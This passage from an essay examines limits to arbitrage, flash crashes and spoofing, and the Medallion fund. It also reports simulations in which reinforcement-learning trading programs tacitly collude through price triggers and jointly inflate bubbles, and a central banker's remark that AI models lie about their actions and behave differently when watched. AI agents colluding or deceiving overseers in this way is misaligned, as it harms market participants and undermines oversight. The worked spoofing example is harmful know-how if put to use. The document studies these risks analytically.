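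Accominotti, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Covered Interest Parity*, collected daily prices from 1921 to 2025 and found that substantial gaps from parity were normal. The only period without them ran from the mid-1990s to 2006, when bank regulation was unusually loose. Parity still fails between the dollar and the Swiss franc, where Borner and Sorg (2026) found a persistent gap that moves sharply around the ends of quarters.

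### A premium on bitcoin

A recent case ended in the sceptics' favour. Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, is the largest corporate buyer of bitcoin, and anyone can look up what its bitcoin is worth. Investors compare this with the company's value using a multiple, which Fortune (2026) defines as the market value of the shares plus debt minus cash, divided by the value of the bitcoin. After Donald Trump's re-election in 2024 the multiple reached 3.4, so buyers of the shares were paying more than three times the price of the bitcoin behind them.

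One defense of the premium is that it let the company increase its bitcoin per share. Suppose a company has 100 shares and 100 bitcoins, and its shares sell for three times the value of the bitcoin behind them. It sells ten new shares and buys 30 bitcoins with the money. It now has 130 bitcoins and 110 shares, or about 1.18 bitcoins per share. The old shareholders have 18% more bitcoin per share, while the new ones paid the price of three bitcoins for each share and got 1.18. Hu (2026) describes this as new shareholders subsidizing existing ones. The company can do this only while the premium lasts, so the premium depended largely on the belief that later buyers would keep paying it.

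To bet against the premium, a trader could buy bitcoin and short Strategy's shares, but would lose money if the premium grew. With $100 on each side at a multiple of 2, the trader would have lost $70 if the multiple rose to 3.4 and bitcoin's price stayed the same. DL News reported that the short seller Jim Chanos began betting against the premium in May 2025 and started closing his position in early November. By August the multiple had dropped to 1.57, according to Fortune (2025). In late July the company had promised, with narrow exceptions, not to issue shares below a multiple of 2.5. It loosened the promise two weeks later and sold nearly 900,000 new shares in August.

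The sale differs from the Palm case because a company that issues its own shares at a premium is selling the overpriced asset without having to borrow anything. The new shares added to the supply, which probably helped bring the premium down. By January 2026 the shares were worth $47 billion, and the bitcoin just under $60 billion. A drop in the company's valuation that June threatened its way of paying for more bitcoin, according to PYMNTS's *Strategy Valuation Drop Threatens Key Bitcoin Funding Engine* (2026). On 20 November the multiple was 0.68, 0.97 or 0.956, depending on the formula, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin treasury company mNAV premium*. Shubnell (2026), in *Saylor says Bitcoin remains secure against quantum threats*, put the company's paper losses on its bitcoin at about $23 billion in early December.

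The premium took about a year to disappear after its peak. Chanos was right and timed his bet well, but a trader who made the same bet in the autumn of 2024 would first have had to withstand losses as the premium rose to its peak.

### Momentum

All of these cases concern pairs of nearly identical assets, where the mistake is plain. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well or badly to keep doing so for some months, is harder to judge. In the classic study, published in 1993, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman simulated buying the American shares that had risen most over six months, selling short those that had risen least, and holding both positions for another six months. From 1965 to 1989 this would have earned about 12% a year. Other researchers have since found momentum in many countries, though not in Japan, and in records that go back to the nineteenth century.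 Fama and his colleague Kenneth French admitted in 1996 that it was the main embarrassment for their model of risk.

Some economists see momentum's return as payment for risk. Momentum is certainly risky. From March to May 2009, as the market recovered from the financial crisis, the tenth of American shares with the worst recent record rose by 163%, while the tenth with the best record rose by only 8%. A trader who had bought $100 of the winners and sold short $100 of the losers would have lost $155. It is harder to explain why a share should become riskier because it has gone up. One suggestion is that a company with improving prospects depends more on profits far in the future, which are easily upset. But the big losses tend to come when the whole market is recovering and most investors are getting richer. In theories of risk, investors usually earn a high return for bearing losses that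 come in bad times, so it is not obvious why they should earn one for these crashes.

A competing explanation for momentum is that investors make mistakes. They may react to news too slowly, so that prices take months to reflect it, or they may chase rising prices and push them too high. Jegadeesh and Titman found that part of the gain disappeared over the following two years. This suggests that some buyers had pushed prices too high, whereas there is no particular reason to expect a reversal if the gain was payment for risk. On balance, the evidence favours the view that momentum began as a mistake.

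Shleifer and Vishny's theory helps explain why such a mistake could last. If a few specialists bet against it with other people's money, a bad year can end their careers, whereas the standard theory assumes that thousands of investors each take a trivial risk. The patterns that survive should then be those that are risky to bet on. Their example is cheap, unfashionable shares, which beat the S&P 500 in only about 60% of years but much more reliably over five-year periods. A manager whose clients judge her every year may avoid such a bet even if she is sure of it. A momentum crash is worse, because it can ruin even a trader who has borrowed nothing.

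Momentum may also matter less today, since even the best pattern Chen and Welch tested in large companies earned very little after they adjusted for luck.

### Which limits would bind an AI trader

An AI trader would need a lot of money to profit from the gaps that are safest to bet on, because those gaps are very small. The yen trade earns 0.25% a year, so making $100,000 a year would tie up $40 million. An AI without that much money would have to borrow and, like any other borrower, would survive only if the gap widened by less than g/r. Better forecasts would help it choose the size of its bets, but they would not make a lender wait for the gap to close.

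Borrowing shares is a similar problem. Palm shares were hard to borrow partly because lenders and borrowers had to find each other, and software might do that faster. But no trader, however intelligent, could have borrowed the 95% of the shares that 3Com could not lend.

The law would also bind an AI, at least indirectly. The 3% rule applies to a bank's whole balance sheet, regardless of who or what chooses the trades. American banks also face limits on trading currency forwards for their own profit, and many investment funds may not borrow heavily or sell short. Even an AI willing to ignore such rules would have to trade through brokers and banks that follow them.

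Search costs are different, because an AI could watch thousands of prices for very little money. This would not have helped with Palm's mispricing, which newspapers had reported. It might help more with obscure mistakes that only a few specialists understand. Shleifer and Vishny's specialists are vulnerable partly because each knows one market, whereas an AI could spread its risk by betting on small gaps in hundreds of markets. However, Long-Term Capital Management tried something similar, and in August 1998 the gaps it had bet on widened together.

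An AI that traded a firm's own profits would have no impatient clients, and could hold a sound position through a bad year if it had not borrowed much. But Shleifer and Vishny point out that a boss who is unsure of a subordinate's ability may close a losing position too early. Similarly, a firm's owner who could not follow the AI's reasoning might shut down the trade after a large loss, even if the AI was right.

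## Crashes, crowding and collusion among traders

Premise 4 of the market argument is that traders compete with each other and do not create new flaws. This premise can fail if trading pushes prices away from their proper values, by accident or by design, or if traders find it more profitable to hold back than to compete.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the price of the E-mini, the Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500, fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and less than half an hour later it was nearly back where it had been. A fall like this, which mostly reverses within minutes, is called a flash crash. It happened even though the E-mini is the most heavily traded bet on American shares and anyone can bet on a fall as easily as on a rise, with no obstacle like the shortage of Palm shares.

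### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In September 2010, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before it, including which account was on each side.

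Share prices were already falling that day, amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a group of mutual funds began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further losses. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of that size by the same group had taken more than five hours.

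| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:41 | The program sells. High-frequency traders and other dealers buy, and so do arbitrageurs, who sell shares in New York at the same moment. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and end up only about 200 contracts richer. The price drops another 1.7%. |
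| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies, and soon it begins to rise. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its price before the fall. |

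Dealers normally buy from sellers who arrive now and sell to buyers who arrive later, but they limit how much they hold in the meantime. Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts did about a third of all trading in the days before the crash, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the other dealers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, large investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other large investors bought, roughly six times what all the dealers together were used to holding. Arbitrageurs bought most of the rest and sold shares to balance their purchases, which spread the fall from Chicago to New York.

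When the high-frequency traders reached their limits, they sold to each other. These sales counted as trading volume, which the program used to set how much it sold. Suppose outside investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then pass each contract on twice more, volume rises to 30,000 and the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared. The program actually sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the halt, an average of 2,700 a minute.

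The five-second halt worked surprisingly well. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during it, and the exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning. The program kept selling until about 2:51, and it sold more contracts after the halt, while the price was rising, than before it. So heavy selling alone can't have been enough to cause the crash, which also required a lack of buyers.

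Economists still disagree about the details of the crash. In an early version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In the later version, they reported that these traders' purchases were related to the price in about the same way during the fall as on the days before, whereas the slower dealers' behaviour changed. Others question the role of the mutual funds. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders waited for a buyer, which pushes the price down less, and that the link between the E-mini and the SPY fund may have broken down. The data firm Nanex argues that all of the program's orders waited for a buyer.

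If the later version is right, the fast traders were following their usual rule of keeping positions small and selling quickly when they grew. That rule is sensible for each firm and harmless in a calm market, but it became dangerous when a very large seller arrived and many firms followed it at once.

### Spoofing and the case of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the American authorities blamed part of the crash on one man, Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow Airport. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing the E-mini market by placing orders he meant to cancel.

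A spoofer makes money from other traders' efforts to read the market. Suppose the E-mini stands at 1,100 and she enters orders to sell 3,000 contracts slightly above that price. Other firms' programs compare the orders waiting on each side and, because there are now more to sell than to buy, lower their own prices by the smallest step, a quarter of a point. She buys 100 contracts at 1,099.75 and cancels her sell orders. When the price returns to 1,100, she sells the contracts for a profit of $1,250, since a quarter of a point is worth $12.50 per contract. She can repeat this all day. The trick depends on competitors treating the list of orders as information, so a false entry is worth more when more traders rely on that list.

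The fake orders had to stay close enough to the market price to look serious but never trade, so Sarao used a program that kept moving them. According to Hedgeweek, a court order found that on 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes and changed its orders over 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the market. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Greenberg Traurig, 2016). According to the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, including the day of the crash. He also admitted gains of at least $12.8 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

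He could be guilty of both crimes without having caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied the day's trading millisecond by millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. Grundfest had been an SEC commissioner (Fortune 2016). The three blamed market conditions and the mutual funds' large order, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*.

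The timing and the amounts support the view that Sarao was not the main cause of the crash. He canceled his orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. If those orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have helped it recover. The mutual funds had sold $1.9 billion of contracts by the time of the halt, about ten times the value of Sarao's orders, and unlike his orders, their sales were real. He also tried the same thing on many other days without a crash. Still, hours of apparent selling pressure may have persuaded some buyers to leave, and the shortage of buyers turned a large sale into a crash, so he probably made the market a little more fragile.

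### Crowded trades in August 2007

The 2010 crash lasted minutes, but in 2007 traders did similar damage to each other over several days, and most market participants did not notice.

Quantitative funds buy the shares that their statistical rules rank highest and sell short the ones ranked lowest. Many hold much the same positions, which is known as crowding, because they learn from the same data and often the same published research. In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of these funds had the worst losses in their history.

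Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that one large fund had closed its positions quickly, probably because a lender demanded cash or the fund decided to cut risk. It sold shares that similar funds owned and bought back shares they had sold short, which caused losses for all of them. They tested the idea on a simple strategy of buying shares that had just done badly and selling short those that had just done well. Without borrowing, the strategy lost 1.2% on the Tuesday, 2.8% on the Wednesday and 2.9% on the Thursday, then gained 5.9% on the Friday. A fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple those figures would have lost a quarter of its money in three days. By Friday evening it would have been down only about 7%, if nobody had forced it to sell on Thursday.

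To see how losses spread, suppose ten funds hold identical positions worth $1 billion each, with $125 million of their own money behind them. One fund closes, and its trades move prices 1% against the others. Each of the nine survivors loses $10 million, or 8% of its own money, and has to cut its positions by about 8% to stay within its borrowing limit. Together they sell about $720 million, which moves prices by a further 0.72%. Each later round is 0.72 times as large as the one before, so prices move about 3.6% in all. With fourteen funds, each round is slightly larger than the one before, and the selling stops only when outsiders step in.

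In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to date the selling. They found a short burst from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally buy what others are rushing to sell withdrew some of their money. Khandani and Lo also found that funds had been reducing similar positions since July and continued until the end of the year. The evidence is indirect because it comes from simulated strategies, not the funds' own books, but a hurried sale explains both the sudden losses and the quick recovery.

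Crowding is a problem for the market argument, which relies on many traders searching for flaws. If those traders use the same method and borrow heavily, each new one makes a forced sale more destructive.

### A chance of profit and a weakness that causes damage

People who call the flash crash proof that markets are full of flaws may mean that it offered a chance to profit, which is the kind of flaw the market argument is about. Or they may mean that it exposed a weakness, a feature of the market that lets ordinary events do great damage.

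The chance to profit was hard to use. Someone who bought E-mini contracts at the lowest price made more than 5% in about twenty minutes, but nobody could tell at 2:45 that the price had reached its lowest point, and a trader who had bought a minute earlier was already losing money. Some individual shares traded for as little as a cent, because dealers who were required to post an offer had posted placeholders that they never expected anybody to use. The exchanges canceled trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price, so anyone who bought for a cent had to give the shares back. The pricing mistakes disappeared quickly once buyers returned, much as premise 2 would predict.

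The damage was easier to find. To limit their losses, many small investors leave a standing order to sell if a share drops to a set level. Someone with a $40 share and an order to sell at $36 might have sold at $17, since no buyer was offering more at that moment. The trade stood because $17 was only 57.5% below the earlier price.

A crash is therefore good evidence that a market has a weakness, but poor evidence that traders could easily profit from it. Competition doesn't fix this kind of weakness, because no trader earns anything by making the whole market sturdier. Someone able to start a crash could profit by selling short first, and someone who wanted to do harm wouldn't need to profit.

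### Safeguards since 2010 and how later crashes went

Regulators made most of the fixes. Within weeks, the head of the SEC described a plan to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. Since 2013, American exchanges have refused trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 halts the whole market for 15 minutes. The SEC also banned placeholder offers and made brokers check orders before they reach an exchange, and Congress outlawed spoofing by name.

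Crashes continued, often in markets the new rules did not cover. On 15 October 2014, the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose by about as much, within twelve minutes. Official investigators found no single cause. In October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon regained much of it. A report from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that a halt in Chicago's currency futures may have made matters worse, because dealers elsewhere relied on the futures price to set their own prices.

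Trading halts also caused trouble in American shares. On 24 August 2015, after a slump in Chinese shares, the exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held, because arbitrageurs could not be sure what those shares were worth or whether they could trade them. In June 2024 a software fault in the price bands let Berkshire Hathaway's main shares, worth over $600,000 each, trade at about $185. The exchanges canceled those trades.

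European shares also crashed on 2 May 2022. According to the British regulators who later fined Citigroup, one of its London traders meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader canceled the rest, and Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%.

The safeguards have made some failures smaller, and a pause in trading can give buyers time to return, as it did in 2010. But traders must also take each new pause rule into account. When an asset trades in several places, pausing trading in one removes information that traders in the others were using.

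### Moving a price on purpose

A trader who pushes up a share's price by buying normally loses money, because selling pushes the price down again. She can still profit overall if she holds a much larger bet on the same price elsewhere.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, alleges that Jane Street, a large American trading firm, made money in this way. In an interim order of July 2025, SEBI said that on certain mornings the firm bought shares and futures in the banks that make up the Bank Nifty index, pushing the index up, while using options to place a much larger bet that the index would fall. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. SEBI says that on 17 January 2024 the firm lost about 0.62 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made about 7.35 billion on the options. If this is correct, the flaw was that traders could place bets on the index that were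 far larger than the trade in its component shares.

Jane Street denies the charge, and no court or tribunal has decided whether it is true. The regulator barred the firm from the market in July 2025 and seized about $570 million, then let it return once it had deposited that sum. The firm described its trades as ordinary index arbitrage, which would involve buying the shares when the options implied a higher price for the index than the shares did. Someone who saw only the trades would find it hard to tell which explanation is right, since both involve buying the shares and betting against the index.

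The dispute is now before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal. In September 2026 Jane Street told the tribunal that surveillance reports by the National Stock Exchange had found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). It repeated its denial in October (Bloomberg, in Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). SEBI replied that the firm had enough material to answer the allegations and should explain its trading (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). The firm wants order logs and details of who was on the other side of its trades. The tribunal reserved its decision on that request on 21 October (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026), so a ruling on the allegation itself is probably some way off.

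### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Premise 4 also fails if traders stop competing. Nine traders who act as a single trader leave half of a pricing mistake uncorrected, whereas nine competing traders would leave a tenth.

Professional human traders have apparently left a simple profit alone for years, even with many competitors in the market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many of the busiest shares on NASDAQ, then a network of dealers, hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in the shares of several of the largest companies began using odd eighths almost at once, and the gap narrowed sharply. Investors sued, and the dealers' firms settled for about $1 billion.

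Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether programs could learn to do the same without talking to each other. They built a simulated market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, other investors buy and sell at random, and a dealer sets the price after seeing the total of all the orders. Reinforcement-learning programs acted as the informed traders, choosing how much to buy or sell in each round. The programs could not exchange messages and were not told to cooperate.

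Each program used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of how much each order size will earn in each situation, where the situation includes the price in the last round. After each round it updates the estimate for the order it has just placed:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly the program updates its estimates, and ρ sets the weight it gives to later rounds. At first the program often tries orders at random, but over time it settles on whichever order has the highest estimate.

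The programs earned higher profits than they would have under competition, and prices reflected less of their information. Dou, Goldstein and Ji trace this to two separate mechanisms.

**Price triggers.** The share in the earlier example trades at $40, is worth $41 and rises by a cent for every thousand shares that traders buy. Two competing traders each buy about 33,300 shares and earn about $11,100. If both buy only 25,000, each earns $12,500. But either could earn about $14,060 by buying 37,500 while the other still buys 25,000.

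Cheating gains her about $1,560 today. If the other trader responds by competing from then on, she loses about $1,390 every time a similar mistake comes up. Holding back is therefore worth it if a dollar in the next round is worth more than 53 cents to her now. With n traders the threshold is

(n+1)² / ((n+1)² + 4n),

which comes to 74 cents for nine traders and 96 cents for ninety-nine. So cooperation gets harder as more traders join, but perhaps less than one would expect. If similar mistakes come up many times a day, money from the next one is worth almost as much as money now, and even ninety-nine patient traders could hold back.

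Catching a cheat is harder, because traders can see the price but not each other's orders. In a price-trigger strategy, each trader holds back while the price stays within the range that cautious trading would produce, and trades aggressively for a while if it moves too far. This works when there is little random buying and selling. If unrelated orders often move the price by 50 cents, nobody will notice the 12.5 cents a cheat adds. Consistent with this, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found price triggers in markets with little random trading, where prices were already not very efficient.

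**A shared learning bias.** The programs also earned extra profits in markets with a lot of random trading, where price triggers cannot work, because they all learned to undervalue large orders. Suppose a large order is equally likely to earn $12,000 or lose $6,000, for an average gain of $3,000, while a small one is equally likely to earn $5,500 or lose $500, for an average of $2,500. A program that loses $6,000 on its first large order lowers its estimate for large orders and switches to small ones, so it never corrects the estimate. If that order had earned $12,000 instead, the program would have kept placing large orders and corrected its estimate. Underestimates therefore tend to persist, and this affects large orders more because their results vary more.

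Real programs average over many rounds, so they are less prone to this error than the example suggests, but they are biased in the same direction. Each program trades too cautiously, and together they trade almost as if they had agreed to do so. A trader without the bias could enter and take the profits they leave, whereas traders using price triggers would notice her and retaliate.

In a later paper on AI planning by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, simulated traders built and burst bubbles together. This is a more serious failure than holding back, because the traders make the pricing error larger. A trader who looks ahead has a reason to do this, since an overpriced asset is still worth buying if she can sell it for more before the price falls. Some professionals have behaved this way. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds held large amounts of technology stock during the bubble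 that ended in 2000, and tended to cut their holdings in a company before its price collapsed.

### How much the simulations show

Aaron Brown, former head of financial market research at the hedge fund manager AQR, objects to the word collusion because in law and in ordinary speech it means an agreement, and these programs made none. The objection is convincing for the learning bias, where programs that all underrate large orders are making the same error. It is less convincing for price triggers, where each program holds back because of what the others would do if it did not. Human cartels keep their members in line the same way. In both cases the pricing mistake stays uncorrected, so premise 4 fails.

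It is unclear whether anything like this happens in real markets. The simulated traders faced the same market for a huge number of rounds, while real conditions change before a program could learn that much from live trading. There were also only a few traders, and no newcomers arrived to take the profit they left. In the share example, a third trader who knew nothing of the arrangement would buy heavily, and the first two would then have little reason to keep holding back. Large, busy markets attract such newcomers all the time, so collusion is more plausible in a small market where the same few firms trade every day.

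Some evidence comes from outside finance. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had apparently begun to let software set their prices. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. Petrol stations can easily catch a cheat because they can see each other's posted prices. Traders on an exchange find it harder to do so.

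### The Bank of England's warnings

In 2026 officials at the Bank of England warned about both crashes and collusion. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that AI trading agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and that this might call for new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). This would be the crowding of August 2007 with AI agents as the traders. She also compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched (now Finance, 2026, *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*).

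The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out whether AI agents follow each other, and what officials could do about it. One option is a kill switch to contain a market meltdown, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). By October the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

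In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month the committee warned that many agents responding to similar information, or interacting across institutions, could add to volatility and to shortages of ready cash (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

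These are forecasts, and the Bank's study of herding had not yet shown whether the agents behave as Breeden fears. But the mechanism she describes is well founded, because it has already occurred with much simpler programs, in the E-mini market and among the quantitative funds. Whether AI makes it worse depends largely on how alike the agents are. If most firms build on a few commercial models, their agents may all try to sell at the same moment. More varied agents could buy when others sell, and the market lacked such buyers at 2:45 on 6 May 2010. A kill switch would be risky in that situation, since it might shut off the buyers along with the sellers.

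## Whether a market that resists people would resist a stronger AI

Even if human traders had removed every pricing mistake they could see, a much better searcher might still find many more. The market argument therefore also depends on premise 5, that a new AI entrant is not far better than the searchers already in the market.

### What it means that you can't beat a market

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too, so the price already reflects everything he knows. His failure to beat the market is no evidence about whether someone who knows more could beat it.

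*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI and mathematics, gives a more exact version of Yudkowsky's point that efficiency is relative to somebody's knowledge. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you in a domain if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligent AI would surely get the number of hydrogen atoms in a star wrong, but you would have no reason to expect its answer to be 10% too high, because the AI would also have thought of any such reason and corrected for it. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

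Both definitions mention an observer, so the verdict can depend on who is observing. When the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible amateur assumes that she has missed something. The chess program Stockfish can find real mistakes in the same game. Watching Carlsen beat amateurs would not show how he would do against Stockfish. In the same way, the poor record of mutual funds is little evidence of what a much better forecaster would earn.

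Share prices are an example of epistemic efficiency only, because a price is an estimate and a stock market does not choose between strategies. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to get the best design for a nuclear power plant by spending a hundred million dollars on a market. The distinction matters on an exchange because some traders profit without forecasting a company's value any better than their rivals. Sarao did so by misleading other firms' programs, and the winners of speed races do so by being faster. An AI that valued companies no better than the market could still find a new trick of this kind.

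A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that few arguments about AI depend on efficiency, since people usually imagine systems that are smarter than humans in some ways and not in others. This makes premise 5 harder to defend, because an AI that was a mediocre trader overall could still make money if it noticed one kind of mistake that everyone else overlooked.

### Why more intelligence might earn little

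A defender of premise 5 can accept all this and reply that extra intelligence gives little advantage in a market. One reason is that prices may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error" because their outcomes are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.

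The argument extends to shares, because tomorrow's price depends mostly on news that nobody has yet. There is also evidence that share prices already reflect a lot of information. Interactive Brokers summarizes a 2026 study by four BlackRock researchers, who found that share prices still forecast companies' later business results impressively well.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. But even if they are right about elections, a slightly better forecaster can still make a fortune from prices that are almost entirely unpredictable. Suppose a trader wins or loses $1 on each bet and is right 51% of the time. With 50 bets a year, she expects to gain $1, and luck typically moves the result by about $7 either way. With 10,000 independent bets, she expects to gain $200, and luck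 typically moves the result by about $100. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar point about small advantages in competition, using an extra 1% a year on investments as an example. Over 30 years, $1 billion grows to about $5.7 billion at 6% and $7.6 billion at 7%.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that the advantage of processing more information shrinks as the horizon gets longer. Complex weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin some days ahead, but a few months ahead nobody does much better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people interact unpredictably. However, they class choosing shares to maximize next week's return as a short-term goal, and they expect AI to do very well at such goals. Their argument therefore supports premise 5 for an investor who buys and waits ten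 years, but counts against it for a trader who can check her results every week.

In *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?*, Robert Shiller imagines a future in which computers have made every price correct and no strategy earns any alpha. He thinks the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox would be less of an obstacle there, since even a tiny profit would pay for running the computers. But he thinks real markets are nowhere near this state, because people trade on hunches and on stories that spread whether or not they are true. If he is right, plenty of prices are still wrong, though the limits to arbitrage would keep traders from profiting from many of them.

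Another reason to doubt the value of intelligence is that the profit from any one pricing mistake is limited. In the earlier example of a share priced at $40 and worth $41, even a trader who hid her orders perfectly could earn no more than $50,000. But a better searcher can look for other mistakes, and someone who found a thousand like this one a year and earned $25,000 from each would make $25 million. Larger mistakes would be even more profitable, because a lone trader's profit grows with the square of the mistake's size, so she would earn $100,000 from a $2 mistake.

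The last reason is that rivals will soon have the same AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barak and Edelman, compare AI with people who use AI themselves, which is clearly the right comparison on an exchange. Each rival who finds the same pricing mistake reduces what the first trader can earn from it. The GPT-4 headline strategy may have declined for this reason.

I think the defence of premise 5 is strongest here, but it holds only once rivals have caught up. Until then, a firm with a better model can profit from pricing mistakes that its rivals can't detect. After that, the market is efficient relative to that model, and premise 5 is true again until someone builds a better one.

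### Thirty years of Medallion

Renaissance Technologies, the investment firm founded by the mathematician and former US government code breaker Jim Simons, is already an example of a searcher far better than the rest. Simons avoided hiring from Wall Street and recruited mathematicians, astrophysicists and code breakers to look for patterns in enormous amounts of data. After two mixed years, the firm's Medallion fund switched to shorter-term trading and earned 56% after fees in 1990. *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) reports that the fund returned almost 40% a year after fees from 1988 to 2023.

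The Medallion Fund averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The finance professor Bradford Cornell concluded in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* that nobody had an adequate explanation for this that was consistent with rational markets. Calvello (2020) replied in *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend* that Cornell was treating investing as an essentially human activity, and that there is no reason why people should be able to follow the method behind such returns.

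Luck is a poor explanation for this record. An ordinary fund that makes money in three years out of four has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of 31 good years in a row, so one or two among many thousands of funds might manage it, but a lucky ordinary fund would not also average 66% a year. Payment for risk is no better an explanation, because the 31 years include the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, the losses of August 2007 and the financial crisis of 2008, and it would be strange for such a risk not to cause a losing year in any of them.

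Medallion is therefore good evidence against premise 5. It traded shares, bonds and commodities in busy markets full of well-paid searchers, and a firm of about 300 people kept finding mistakes that the others missed. Rivals knew this was possible, tried hard to copy it, and had three decades of increasingly cheap computing power, but the returns did not fall. So a better searcher may keep its lead much longer than the headline strategy did, at least if it keeps its methods secret.

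The size of the fund supports the other side. Simons believed that its algorithms would stop working if it grew too large. He closed it to new money in 1993, removed all outside investors in 2005 and paid out the profits every year, which kept the fund at around $10 billion. If the profits had stayed in and kept earning 40% a year, $10 billion would have become more than $8 trillion in 20 years, and trades on that scale would have moved prices far too much. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year. That is a huge sum for 300 people, but it is about the same as Aquilina and colleagues' estimate for latency arbitrage worldwide, and small compared with the markets it came from.

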